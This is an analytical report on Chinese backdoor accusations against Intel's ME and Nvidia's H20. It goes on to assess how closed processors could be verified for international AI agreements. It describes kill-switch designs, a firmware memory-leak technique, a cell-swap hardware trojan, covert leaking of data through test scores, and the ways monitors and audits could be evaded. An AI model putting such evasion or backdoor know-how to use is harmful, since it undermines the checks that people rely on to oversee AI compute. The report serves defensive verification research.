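| The ME is part of AMT | The wrong way round: AMT is one application that runs on the ME, and many models lack it |
| Once active, it allows remote access whatever the operating system | True of AMT |
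| Users cannot disable the ME | Out of date: owners have been able to halt most of it since 2017 |
| A 2017 flaw let attackers log in to AMT with an empty response | Right |
| In 2017 researchers found an undocumented switch named after an NSA programme | Right, and Intel confirmed the connection |
| The NSA is suspected of having set this switch | Intel says it made the change for computer manufacturers, whose customer was evaluating the programme |

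The association cited the security researcher Damien Zammit for its claim that users cannot disable the ME, and said he had called the ME a backdoor. Zammit was writing in 2016, before anyone outside Intel had published the HAP bit. According to Softpedia, one of his complaints was that nobody could audit the ME's firmware, so researchers could not search it for alleged NSA backdoors. That is a good reason to distrust the ME, but it is not the same as finding a backdoor. The association contradicts its own claim in the next paragraph, where it describes the HAP bit, which lets users disable the ME.

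The association's main conclusion was that if the NSA uses the bit to turn off the ME on its own computers, while all other Intel processors run the ME by default, the agency could build an "ideal monitoring environment" in which only it is protected and everyone else is "naked". English-language reports tended to omit this condition. In the Reuters story that CNN published, the association says the systems embedded in Intel's processors are vulnerable to backdoors created by the NSA, which is a stronger claim than the Chinese text makes.

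The conclusion holds only if the NSA ran its machines with the bit set and other owners lacked the same protection. The NSA likely did so on some machines, although Intel mentioned only an evaluation. Other owners lacked the protection only until 2017, when the bit became public. By the time the association wrote its article, Chinese manufacturers could have been setting it on their own machines for seven years.

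Finally, the accusation requires that the NSA had a way into the machines that were still running the ME. The association's only evidence for this was the AMT login flaw, which anyone could have used and which Intel had fixed in 2017. Running more software makes a computer easier to attack, but does not show that anyone is watching it.

The association's remaining point, that the ME's hardware and software are closed and its security rests mainly on Intel's promises, is harder to answer. Researchers have since reverse-engineered much of the firmware, so Intel's promises are not the only evidence, but a foreign government still cannot inspect the source code or be sure what firmware Intel will sign next. The EFF had made a similar complaint in 2017 without suggesting that Intel was spying for anyone. A TechRepublic columnist also distrusted the ME but doubted that Intel had built it with malicious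 intent.

### Why no review followed

The association is close to the government but not part of it. According to TrendForce's *China Cyberspace Security Association Urges Probe into Intel's Security Flaws* (2024), it was founded in 2016 with official approval, and its members include China's major internet companies, security firms and research institutes. Its chairman, Zhao Zeliang, was a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, until the end of 2023. Trivium China, which reports this in *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024), could not tell whether the regulator had asked for the article or the association was being overzealous. But Wu, in *Micron, Intel, Tesla get hit with collateral damage*, described such associations as proxies.

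Pandaily's *Intel Responds to Accusations of “Cybersecurity Threat” Warned by Chinese Authorities* prints the short reply Intel gave the next day. Intel said it had operated in China for nearly 40 years, obeyed the law wherever it did business, put safety and quality first, and would talk to the authorities to clear up any doubts. It did not mention the ME or the NSA. This omission proves little, since China provided more than a quarter of Intel's revenue and a public argument with people close to the regulator might have made things worse.

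The threat was credible because China had recently carried it out against Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Since 2020 the CAC and a dozen other departments have been able to review technology that might affect national security. *China's cybersecurity association calls for national security investigation of Intel products* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reports that the CAC announced a review of Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products. Many observers saw this as retaliation for US export controls.

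Intel did not receive the same treatment, at least publicly. In August 2025, Geopolitechs wrote that the government had taken no substantial action on the association's request, and no review seems to have become public since. Trivium China had noted at the outset that the CAC never gave a public warning before launching a review, so the association's article may have been a warning instead of a review.

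Another reason may be China's dependence on Intel. The association's own figures put Intel's share of the Chinese market at about 77% of desktop processors and 81% of laptop processors in 2021, and 91% of x86 server processors in 2022. A ban would have hurt Chinese computer makers and data centres badly. According to March 2024 reports cited in Silicon UK's *Intel Denies Chinese Claims Of Security Issues*, the government had chosen a slower method, with guidelines to phase out Intel and AMD processors in government computers.

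### Washington buys a share of Intel

In August 2025, ten months after the association's article, the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel. Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares. The money came from grants the government had awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act, but not yet paid. According to the announcement, the government would have no seat on the board and no special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters.

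The association had argued that Intel's subsidies tied it to the US government, and the government's shareholding makes that argument easier to make. The shareholding has less effect on the chips themselves, because it does not include access to Intel's signing keys, and the government could already issue legal orders to Intel before it owned any shares. As a shareholder, the government would also lose money if anyone found a deliberate backdoor and foreign customers left. But a Chinese official deciding which processors to trust is unlikely to give much weight to the terms of a passive investment, and Intel can no longer say that it is independent of the US government.

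### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within US limits on what it could sell to China, but the Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia.

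Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's short notice. The regulator said that serious security problems had recently been exposed in Nvidia's chips, but did not specify them. It was concerned because US lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". It told Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to hand over supporting material.

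Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also reports the experts as saying that the technologies "have matured". But security expert Bruce Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes an English report in which the experts say that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. This is a stronger claim, because a company can have a mature technology without putting it in every product. The notice did not say that the H20 contained either feature.

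The lawmakers were presumably the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, which Congress was then considering. Their bill is poor evidence of a hidden feature, because Congress would have less need to require location checks if the chips already performed them. The regulator did not name its experts, but one may be Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill who has designed chips. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, quotes Foster as saying that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands.

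The regulator's claim about location tracking was closer to the truth than Nvidia's supporters allowed at the time. The optional location software that Reuters reported on that December showed that "mature" was a fair description of the technology, although the software was not a secret feature of the H20. Nobody has produced similar support for the claim about remote shutdown.

According to Geopolitechs, Chinese law does not usually treat a summons like Nvidia's as a penalty, and the largest likely fine for a company is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Nvidia had more reason to fear a full security review like the one that had shut Micron out of critical infrastructure.

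### What Nvidia denied

Nvidia said on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and a Chinese version followed the next day, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Denies AI Chip Has Backdoors* (2025).

Nvidia's statement was partly aimed at Washington. It was a response to "pundits and policymakers" who wanted to require kill switches, which Nvidia warned would harm America's economy and national security. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It argued that no secret backdoor could be good, because hackers would eventually find and use it. As a historical example, it cited the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found serious flaws.

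This is a sensible argument against building a kill switch and gives Nvidia a commercial reason not to have built one, but it does little to prove that none exists. In its statement, Nvidia said trustworthy products need "independent validation", but it did not name any outside body that had examined the H20 or offer any firmware for inspection. If Nvidia gave the regulator the supporting material it had asked for, neither side has published it.

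The denial also covers less than its title suggests. Nvidia contrasted switches wired into the hardware with optional software that the customer controls. The signed firmware on a GPU's management processors fits neither category, so even if the whole statement is true, customers still depend on what Nvidia chooses to sign later. Nvidia also did not mention its own 2021 mining limiter.

### Three designs for a kill switch

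On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that Samaa TV describes as affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, described how such controls might work. A machine translation of its article survives as Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). The article is the most detailed public version of the Chinese case, and its designs are worth taking seriously as engineering.

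Someone could add a circuit to the H20's power management that triggers after the chip has run for a set time or reached a certain temperature or voltage. The circuit would then cut power to the core or push its voltage to a level that causes errors. The article's example is a chip that shuts down after 500 hours.

This would work without a network connection, because the chip would only have to keep a count that survives being switched off. An expert at Qianxin, a Chinese security company, told the account that such a circuit was relatively easy to add during production, though expensive. But 500 hours is just under 21 days of continuous use, and Nvidia had been selling H20s in China before the ban in April 2025. If those chips had contained this timer, large numbers of them would have failed in data centres within weeks. A timer set for several years, or one that waits for a rare combination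 of conditions, would not have caused failures yet.

Nvidia could change the GPU's start-up firmware to check for a valid licence or an approved location. If the check failed, the firmware could stop the GPU from starting, switch off some features or make it run more slowly.

The licence part is quite feasible. The GPU already refuses firmware without a valid signature, and a permit with an expiry date could use similar cryptography. Checking location is harder, because the GPU would need software on the host computer to help it exchange messages with a distant server. Treating a missing reply as a failure would stop every H20 in a data centre without an internet connection, which the owners would notice at once, while treating it as a pass would let them defeat the check by disconnecting the network.

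Customers who want the newest CUDA features have to install driver updates from Nvidia. An update could carry the instruction that activates a backdoor. The account wrote that, with an internet connection, the update could also track the chip, copy files, record keystrokes and capture the screen.

Of the three designs, this one fits best with how Nvidia's GPUs work. The driver package already contains closed GPU firmware, so Nvidia would not need to have hidden anything in the chip before selling it. A malicious driver could read files on the host computer, but keystrokes and screenshots are an odd concern for a server, which usually has neither a keyboard nor a screen. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the old driver, testing a new one on a few isolated machines first, and monitoring what the servers send out. The test would miss an instruction that lay dormant during it.

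Yuyuan Tantian made another observation that applies to all three. Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively in China, so a backdoor in it would affect hardly anyone else. That removes a common objection to the idea of a planted flaw, which is that it would endanger the planter's own country. Selling so few H20s abroad would also leave fewer foreign researchers with one to examine.

None of this shows that any of the three exists. The article describes what someone could do, and reports no circuit, code, network traffic or unexplained failure from an actual H20. The closest it comes to evidence is the CNAS report's remark that leading AI chips already have many of the features that on-chip governance needs. On-chip governance was a think tank's public proposal, not a mechanism that the United States had "systematically designed", as the account claimed, and the chip features it needs also have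 ordinary security uses.

The account nevertheless concluded that the H20 was unsafe for China. It added that the chip had only about 20% of the H100's computing power and missed a Chinese energy-saving standard, performing 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt against a required 0.5. It said readers could "of course" choose not to buy it. A chip's speed and efficiency have no bearing on whether it contains a backdoor, but they are relevant in an article meant to discourage people from buying it.

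Neither the regulator nor Yuyuan Tantian raised the danger of a false attestation, which matters most for AI tests inside enclaves because it could go unnoticed. A shutdown would interrupt a test between rival states, but both sides would know about it.

### Outside experts on the H20

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was "skeptical" that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor, and noted the lack of detail in the regulator's announcement. Schneier relayed the accusation without saying whether he believed it. Readers of his blog argued about it, and several doubted that a remote command could reach a GPU in an isolated data centre. One said that a chip could instead require a regular signal to keep working, but that owners would quickly notice this. Another thought the more likely danger was a specially crafted input that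 locks up the chip, which isolation would not necessarily stop.

On the Chinese side, the Qianxin expert thought the most flexible way to install a backdoor would be through software, or a mix of software and hardware, and that other countries needed their own software as well as their own chips. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expected similar inquiries into other American chips. The Qianxin expert spoke about what was possible and Triolo about whether anyone had shown it, so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. No expert on either side claimed to have found a backdoor by examining an H20.

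Most of the disagreement was about motive. Chen (2025) noted in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the H20's return to the market. Chinese doubts about the H20 had grown after US officials publicly called it a less advanced chip whose sale would slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. A government that wanted to protect Huawei had reason to discourage purchases of the H20 whether or not it believed the chip had a backdoor. But the same officials had also given China reason for suspicion by openly discussing how to track exported chips.

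### After the summons

Over the following weeks, the Chinese authorities sent companies notices advising them not to use the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the advice was strongest for government and national security work. Testing an AI model under an agreement with the United States would be that kind of work. Even if the H20 has no backdoor, Chinese officials would have to explain why they were relying on an American GPU that they had advised their own companies not to use.

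In September 2025 a different Chinese regulator provisionally found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. The case concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). The regulator had opened it in December 2024, months before anyone raised the H20's security. Analysts saw the announcement as a way to gain leverage in another round of trade talks, then under way in Madrid, according to Fortune (2025).

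The CAC appears never to have published a finding on the H20. It has not said what Nvidia told it, whether it tested any chips, or whether it still considers the matter open. If Chinese government laboratories had found a backdoor, publishing the proof would have embarrassed Washington and helped Chinese chipmakers, so the lack of published proof is evidence against the accusation. The evidence is weak because a state that found a backdoor might prefer to study it in secret, and a competent search might miss a well-hidden one.

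By 2026 the dispute had moved to a more powerful chip, the H200. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell it to China on condition that the chips passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. This route would give a suspicious customer a new worry, because US authorities could access every chip before delivery, though nobody has reported tampering. In early November, CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

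Chinese officials' recent complaints have mostly been about losing access to American chips. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States restricted the remote use of AI chips. *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused the United States of overusing "national security" when reporters asked about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought several H200s.

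A government can call a supplier's chips unsafe and still protest when they become harder to get, because it may need them now but think them too risky to depend on for long. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reads Chinese policy this way. In a commentary summarised in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*, it argued on 3 December that Beijing wants Nvidia out of the Chinese market eventually but is trying to secure the company's chips for now.

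## What outside checks can establish about a closed processor

Neither China's regulator nor Nvidia has published results from an outside examination of the H20, but researchers have examined other chips. Google's security staff have read AMD's firmware source code, and researchers in Germany have photographed the circuits inside finished chips. Each method would reveal some hidden functions and miss others. An owner who is still unsure can limit what a hidden function could do by disconnecting the network, comparing chips from different vendors or monitoring the chip with separate equipment.

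### Google's review of AMD's firmware

*AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes several months of work on the PSP in Milan, AMD's third EPYC generation. According to Forshaw (2022), AMD gave the Google team source code and production chips. The reviewers read the code, sent large numbers of malformed commands to the enclave firmware, and ran a standard set of tests for known cryptographic mistakes. They also plugged in a device that could send arbitrary messages over PCIe, as a malicious add-in card might.

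The reviewers found 19 flaws, which AMD fixed. One of them let the host read an enclave's memory a byte at a time. The PSP kept intermediate results in a 20-kilobyte scratch area and did not clear it between commands. One command encrypted data and computed a check code over it, but a bug could make the code also cover 16 extra bytes left in the scratch area by an earlier command. The reviewers arranged to know 15 of those bytes already. The remaining byte had only 256 possible values, so they tried each until the check code matched, then moved along by one byte and repeated. A similar attack recovered part of a private key that identifies the platform. Nothing in the review suggests that either leak was deliberate.

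The review also had gaps. It concentrated on the enclave firmware and its cryptographic code. It excluded physical attacks and attacks that repeatedly read encrypted memory to look for patterns. The reviewers relied on AMD's engineers to confirm whether software on the host could see the PSP's power use.

Some outside tests can find a mistake but not a well-made backdoor. For example, statistical tests of the PSP's random number generator found no bias, but they would also find none if the generator calculated its output from a secret known to the vendor, because that output would look random to everyone else.

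Cohen and colleagues concluded that the firmware "meets a high security bar". They listed in its favour a signing key tied to the firmware version, a protection that Shen and Qin defeated in 2026 on the same generation of chips. In August 2024, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed three more firmware flaws in Milan and its successor Genoa, which the review either missed or came too early to catch. So even capable reviewers with the source code can miss serious problems, and someone planting a flaw would try to make it harder to find than an accidental one.

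Other reviews have followed the same pattern. Google's examination of Intel's TDX found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, according to CRN's *Intel*. One of the five let a malicious host read an enclave's entire memory after the enclave had passed attestation. AMD (2022) credits the fixes in its May 2022 bulletin to security reviews with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These American companies sell cloud services that run on the chips they reviewed, so they have a strong reason to find flaws, but a Chinese official who suspects the US government may not count them as outsiders.

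### Published source code and the signed firmware

In 2023 AMD published the source code of its enclave firmware for Genoa. According to IT-Online, the company wanted to let customers review the technology thoroughly. The licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) Firmware License*, also gives transparency as the reason.

Reading the source code doesn't show whether the chip runs it. The standard way to check is a reproducible build, in which an outsider compiles the source with the same tools and settings as the vendor, removes the vendor's signature from the official firmware, and compares the two files byte by byte. If they match, the source is genuine. AMD labels its release as the source of Genoa firmware version 1.55.25, so outsiders know which file to compare it with.

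Outsiders apparently can't compile the SEV firmware source that AMD published. A commenter in a forum thread on Phoronix's *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* complained that the release lacks header files and build scripts and covers only one of the programs on the PSP. A commenter on Hacker News likewise wrote that the code does not build and that parts are missing. These remarks are informal, but they agree, and no outsider seems to have published a build that matches the signed firmware. An analyst could still take the signed firmware apart and compare it with the source one function at a time, which would probably expose a large addition but might well miss a small change to a single check.

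An exact match would also cover only one version of one program for one generation of chips, and it would not rule out a special build for one buyer. More generally, firmware attests to itself during secure start-up, so malicious firmware might conceal its own presence, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND. They suggest that inspectors may have to open the chip and read the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only for the first piece of code to run.

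### Open designs for the root of trust

Some projects publish the hardware design too. OpenTitan, which Google started with the non-profit lowRISC, is an open design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is a smaller open design. Vendors can build it into a larger chip, such as a CPU or GPU, to check that chip's firmware and sign its attestations.

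With an open design, outsiders can look for backdoors in the circuit plans as well as the code without asking the vendor for access, but this doesn't show that the manufactured chip matches the plans. Baker and colleagues also warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. Inspectors would have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it. For example, a GPU could contain a flawless Caliptra block beside a closed management processor that can read the same memory, and the vendor would still sign the closed processor's firmware.

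People also can't simply run an AI model on an open chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions OpenTitan as a precedent for open processors, but notes that they are far slower than leading AI hardware. They could protect the start of the chain of checks, but the model itself would still run on a large closed chip.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining open hardware designs with imaging so that buyers could check whether a chip matches its published design instead of trusting the manufacturer.

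### Looking for added circuits under a microscope

The best published test of this idea comes from Bochum, Germany. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried to find changes in four real chips containing 3.4 million logic cells in total. A logic cell is a small standard circuit that performs one simple operation, such as reversing a signal.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test on chips that a factory had already made. The researchers could not alter the chips, so one of them changed each chip's plan in ten places. The others did not know what to look for or where. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, took thousands of pictures of the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the plan.

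| Size of the chip's features | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the chip with the smallest features, and current AI chips have much smaller features still. The team thought a cleaner room, better microscopes and better software would help.

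A follow-up paper, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), found that better pictures may not be enough. The researchers compared the cells by their vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. Their method caught every change in the original test. But in the 28-nanometre chip they also found five pairs of cells that have different functions but identical patterns of dots. Most such pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it.

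Dorschel and colleagues used these pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. They did not manufacture the altered core, but they had pictures of the same cells from the earlier study. This backdoor would be easy to notice in use because forbidden requests would succeed. One that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps. Chip designers can avoid the problem by not using the lookalike cells, with little downside.

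Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors can only examine a sample and hope that the others are the same. Imaging slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that pace, one microscope would need more than three years to image 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of an H100. Baker and colleagues suggest using many microscopes at once, each on a different layer or a different copy of the chip, or scanning only the parts that matter for security.

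Both German studies assume an honest designer and a dishonest factory or courier, which is their main weakness for testing the suspicions about Intel and Nvidia. A scan compares the chip with the designer's own plan, so if Nvidia had put a backdoor in the plan, even a perfect scan would show a match. Inspectors would also have to understand the plan, and Nvidia would have to give them one of its most valuable secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available methods and concludes that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral bodies that could inspect manufacturers' confidential data.

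### How far a check should change someone's mind

The effect of such evidence can be worked out with simple arithmetic. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real chip.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a chip contains a hidden channel. When new evidence arrives, the buyer multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if a channel exists than if it does not.

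Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in the chip's management processor. Serious flaws are common even in products without a channel, so finding one might be only 1.2 times as likely if a channel exists. The probability of a channel would then rise from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 5.9% (odds of 1.2 to 19).

Suppose an audit with a 30% chance of catching a hidden channel finds nothing. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result is certain if there is no channel and 70% likely if there is one. The probability of a channel therefore falls from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 3.6% (0.7 to 19). A clean result from an audit with a 90% chance of catching a channel would lower it from 5% to about 0.5% (0.1 to 19).

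A rival government that starts at 50% will do the same arithmetic and reach very different numbers:

| New evidence | Buyer who starts at 5% | Rival who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A serious flaw, 1.2 times as likely with a channel | 5.9% | 54.5% |
| A clean audit that catches 30% of channels | 3.6% | 41.2% |
| A clean audit that catches 90% of channels | 0.5% | 9.1% |

Weak evidence barely changes either side's odds, because it multiplies them by a number close to one, so both sides can reasonably continue to disagree. Only strong evidence can bring both estimates below a level that either side would accept, and even after the 90% audit, the rival would still put the chance of a hidden channel at one in eleven. A second audit of the same quality would reduce that to about 1%, but only if it did not share the first one's blind spots. A second team reading the same incomplete source code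 would add much less.

Rivals are also likely to disagree about how good an audit was. The table applies only if both accept the 90% figure. If the rival thinks that an American company would catch an American government's backdoor only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers its estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 50% to just 47%. If the rival suspects the chip's designer, a scan comparing the chip with the designer's plan should not change that estimate at all.

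Nobody knows the detection rate for any of these methods, because no one has tested them on a real, deliberately hidden channel in a commercial management processor. Google's 19 findings show that its team was good at finding bugs, but not what share of the flaws hidden by a skilled saboteur it would have found.

### Cutting the network

Containment could help states that will never agree on such a percentage, since it limits the harm from a hidden function whether or not one exists. The common methods work against different dangers:

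| Hidden function | Disconnecting the network | Comparing two vendors' chips | Monitors outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote command | Blocks it | Reveals it if only one chip obeys and the result changes | Can record the incoming message |
| Built-in timer that stops the chip | No effect | Leaves a spare, unless both have timers | Record the failure afterwards |
| Secret data sent to a distant party | Blocks most of it | Adds a second possible leak | Can record or limit what goes out |
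| False attestation | No effect | Reveals it only if both chips run the same test and the results differ | May reveal it if someone repeats the computation |

Disconnecting the machine from the network is the cheapest method. Baker and colleagues also recommend it for monitoring devices, because it prevents them from sending data out and prevents anyone from sabotaging many of them with one message. It does not stop a timer or a trigger hidden in files that someone loads by hand.

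Unplugging the machine does not keep a false attestation from getting out, because an attestation is a short signed message that the test requires someone to carry out of the room. Unplugging also makes no difference if the person who signed the message had a stolen or copied key.

The score also has to leave the room, and it can carry hidden information. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, or a little under 7 bits. Malicious firmware that controlled the score could send out a 128-bit encryption key in about 20 tests, but it could never send out the billions of numbers that make up a model this way.

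Isolation also protects the two sides unequally. When an AI developer's model runs on a foreign rival's machine, cutting the machine off from outside networks stops the chip from sending the rival's test questions abroad. It does much less for the developer, whose main worry is the rival, because the rival is in the same building as the machine and can read leaked weights without a network.

### Using two vendors' chips

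An enclave that joins an Intel CPU to an Nvidia GPU is no safer for using two vendors' chips, since either chip could leak the data. A second vendor helps only if its chip runs the whole test separately and someone compares the results. Baker and colleagues suggest this for an inspecting state's own equipment, as a way to detect a backdoor that becomes active in only one supplier's device.

The claim covers only "uncoordinated" backdoors. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so one government could give all three the same order. For a check between the United States and China, an American chip and a Chinese one would be a better pair. Changing the score unnoticed would then require both chips to give the same wrong answer.

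The comparison is difficult because different chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and a small difference early in an AI model's answer can change everything after it. The two sides would have to decide in advance how much difference to accept, and a careful saboteur could stay within that limit. The second copy of the model's weights would also increase the risk of a leak.

### Watching from outside the chip

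Another method leaves the AI chip untrusted and records what goes in and out of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for a whole data centre, meant to let one state check another's claims about its AI work. It would work as follows:

1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world runs through the gateway.
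2. The gateway rewrites parts of each message that could hide a signal, such as freely chosen port numbers, and evens out the timing. Both states contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither can choose them.
3. It computes a hash of the message's contents and sends only the hash to the inspecting state.
4. A passive optical splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The owner can confirm that it contains only the correct hashes.
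5. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The owner takes the matching data to a secure facility, where both sides can check it without the inspectors seeing it.

Step 5 requires checking only a sample of the records. If the owner had falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records would have about a 96% chance of exposing this.

This design does not require a processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own equipment and on simple optical parts that it can inspect. The gateway is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

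This check is meant to catch a dishonest data-centre owner, but it would also make it harder for a vendor's hidden channel to send data out. A chip could still do hidden work inside the building, but the check would stop it from sending the results out through the cables. Guards and sensors would have to rule out a secret radio link. Some harmless-looking data, such as GPU temperatures, could also carry a message, so the two states would need rules limiting how much of it could leave.

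Monitors closer to the chips would reveal more but are harder to build. According to Baker and colleagues, a monitor between servers might have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Connections between individual AI chips can be ten times faster, and Nvidia's are proprietary. Power meters are simpler. They could reveal a large undeclared training run but would be very unlikely to reveal a backdoor that changed one answer in a test.

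### What studies of AI agreements say about vendor enclaves

Recent studies of how states could check each other's AI work mostly conclude that vendors' enclaves are not yet good enough for rivals to rely on. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, make the most detailed case. One hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and roots of trust in 2024. Flaws in the silicon usually cannot be fixed, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

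The paper does not rule out enclaves. Because they work inside the chip, they could eventually give more precise answers than any outside monitor, and existing ones might prove secure enough. Baker and colleagues want states to combine enclaves with network monitors, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They think the methods that rely on people could start soonest. The technical methods, including outside monitors, could probably be evaded until researchers have done much more work on them.

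*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors could rerun parts of a rival's AI work. Both sides would need confidence that none of the companies in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, Intel and the chip manufacturer TSMC, had introduced a vulnerability. According to the paper, this might take years of collaboration, though several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure chips.

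*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates enclaves as needing more research before regulators or treaty inspectors can depend on them, and as better suited to small tests on a single GPU than to checking a full training run. The single-GPU limit is partly out of date, since Nvidia now advertises protected connections between up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but a large training run uses thousands.

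The firmest rejection is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI-safety group. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Under the paper's rules, a state should never trust a chip made abroad, even after inspecting it. Cankaya prefers network monitors built from several simple devices with different supply chains, so that each side can compare the devices' results.

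Cankaya also argues that these defences need not be perfect, because a state that wants to cheat without being caught has to get past every layer each time. But a mismatch could also come from a software error or a faulty part. The two states would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, because the agreement will soon collapse if every fault counts as cheating, and a cheat will always have an excuse if none does.

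These studies are not fully independent. Cankaya is also the lead author of the gateway design, and Baker and colleagues thank Cankaya and several other researchers in this small field for comments. Their shared distrust of enclaves is still well founded, because researchers have extracted signing keys from both Intel's and AMD's server chips.

For a single test of an AI model, the most practical alternative may be a small group of computers in a room with two layers of security, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers in the inner room. The side with the secret model controls the outer room, blocks cables and radio signals, and searches people as they leave. Bribery is still a risk, but any company with secrets in its own data centre already accepts that risk.

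In the example, the rival would bring computers it trusted to report the score correctly, and the developer would rely on walls and guards to keep anyone from taking its model. Afterwards the two sides would have to wipe or destroy the computers, because they would have held a copy of the weights. A Chinese evaluator could use Chinese chips, so the result would not depend on whether Nvidia's denials were true. But the developer would have to adapt its model to those chips, and both sides would need to agree that the adapted version behaved like the original.
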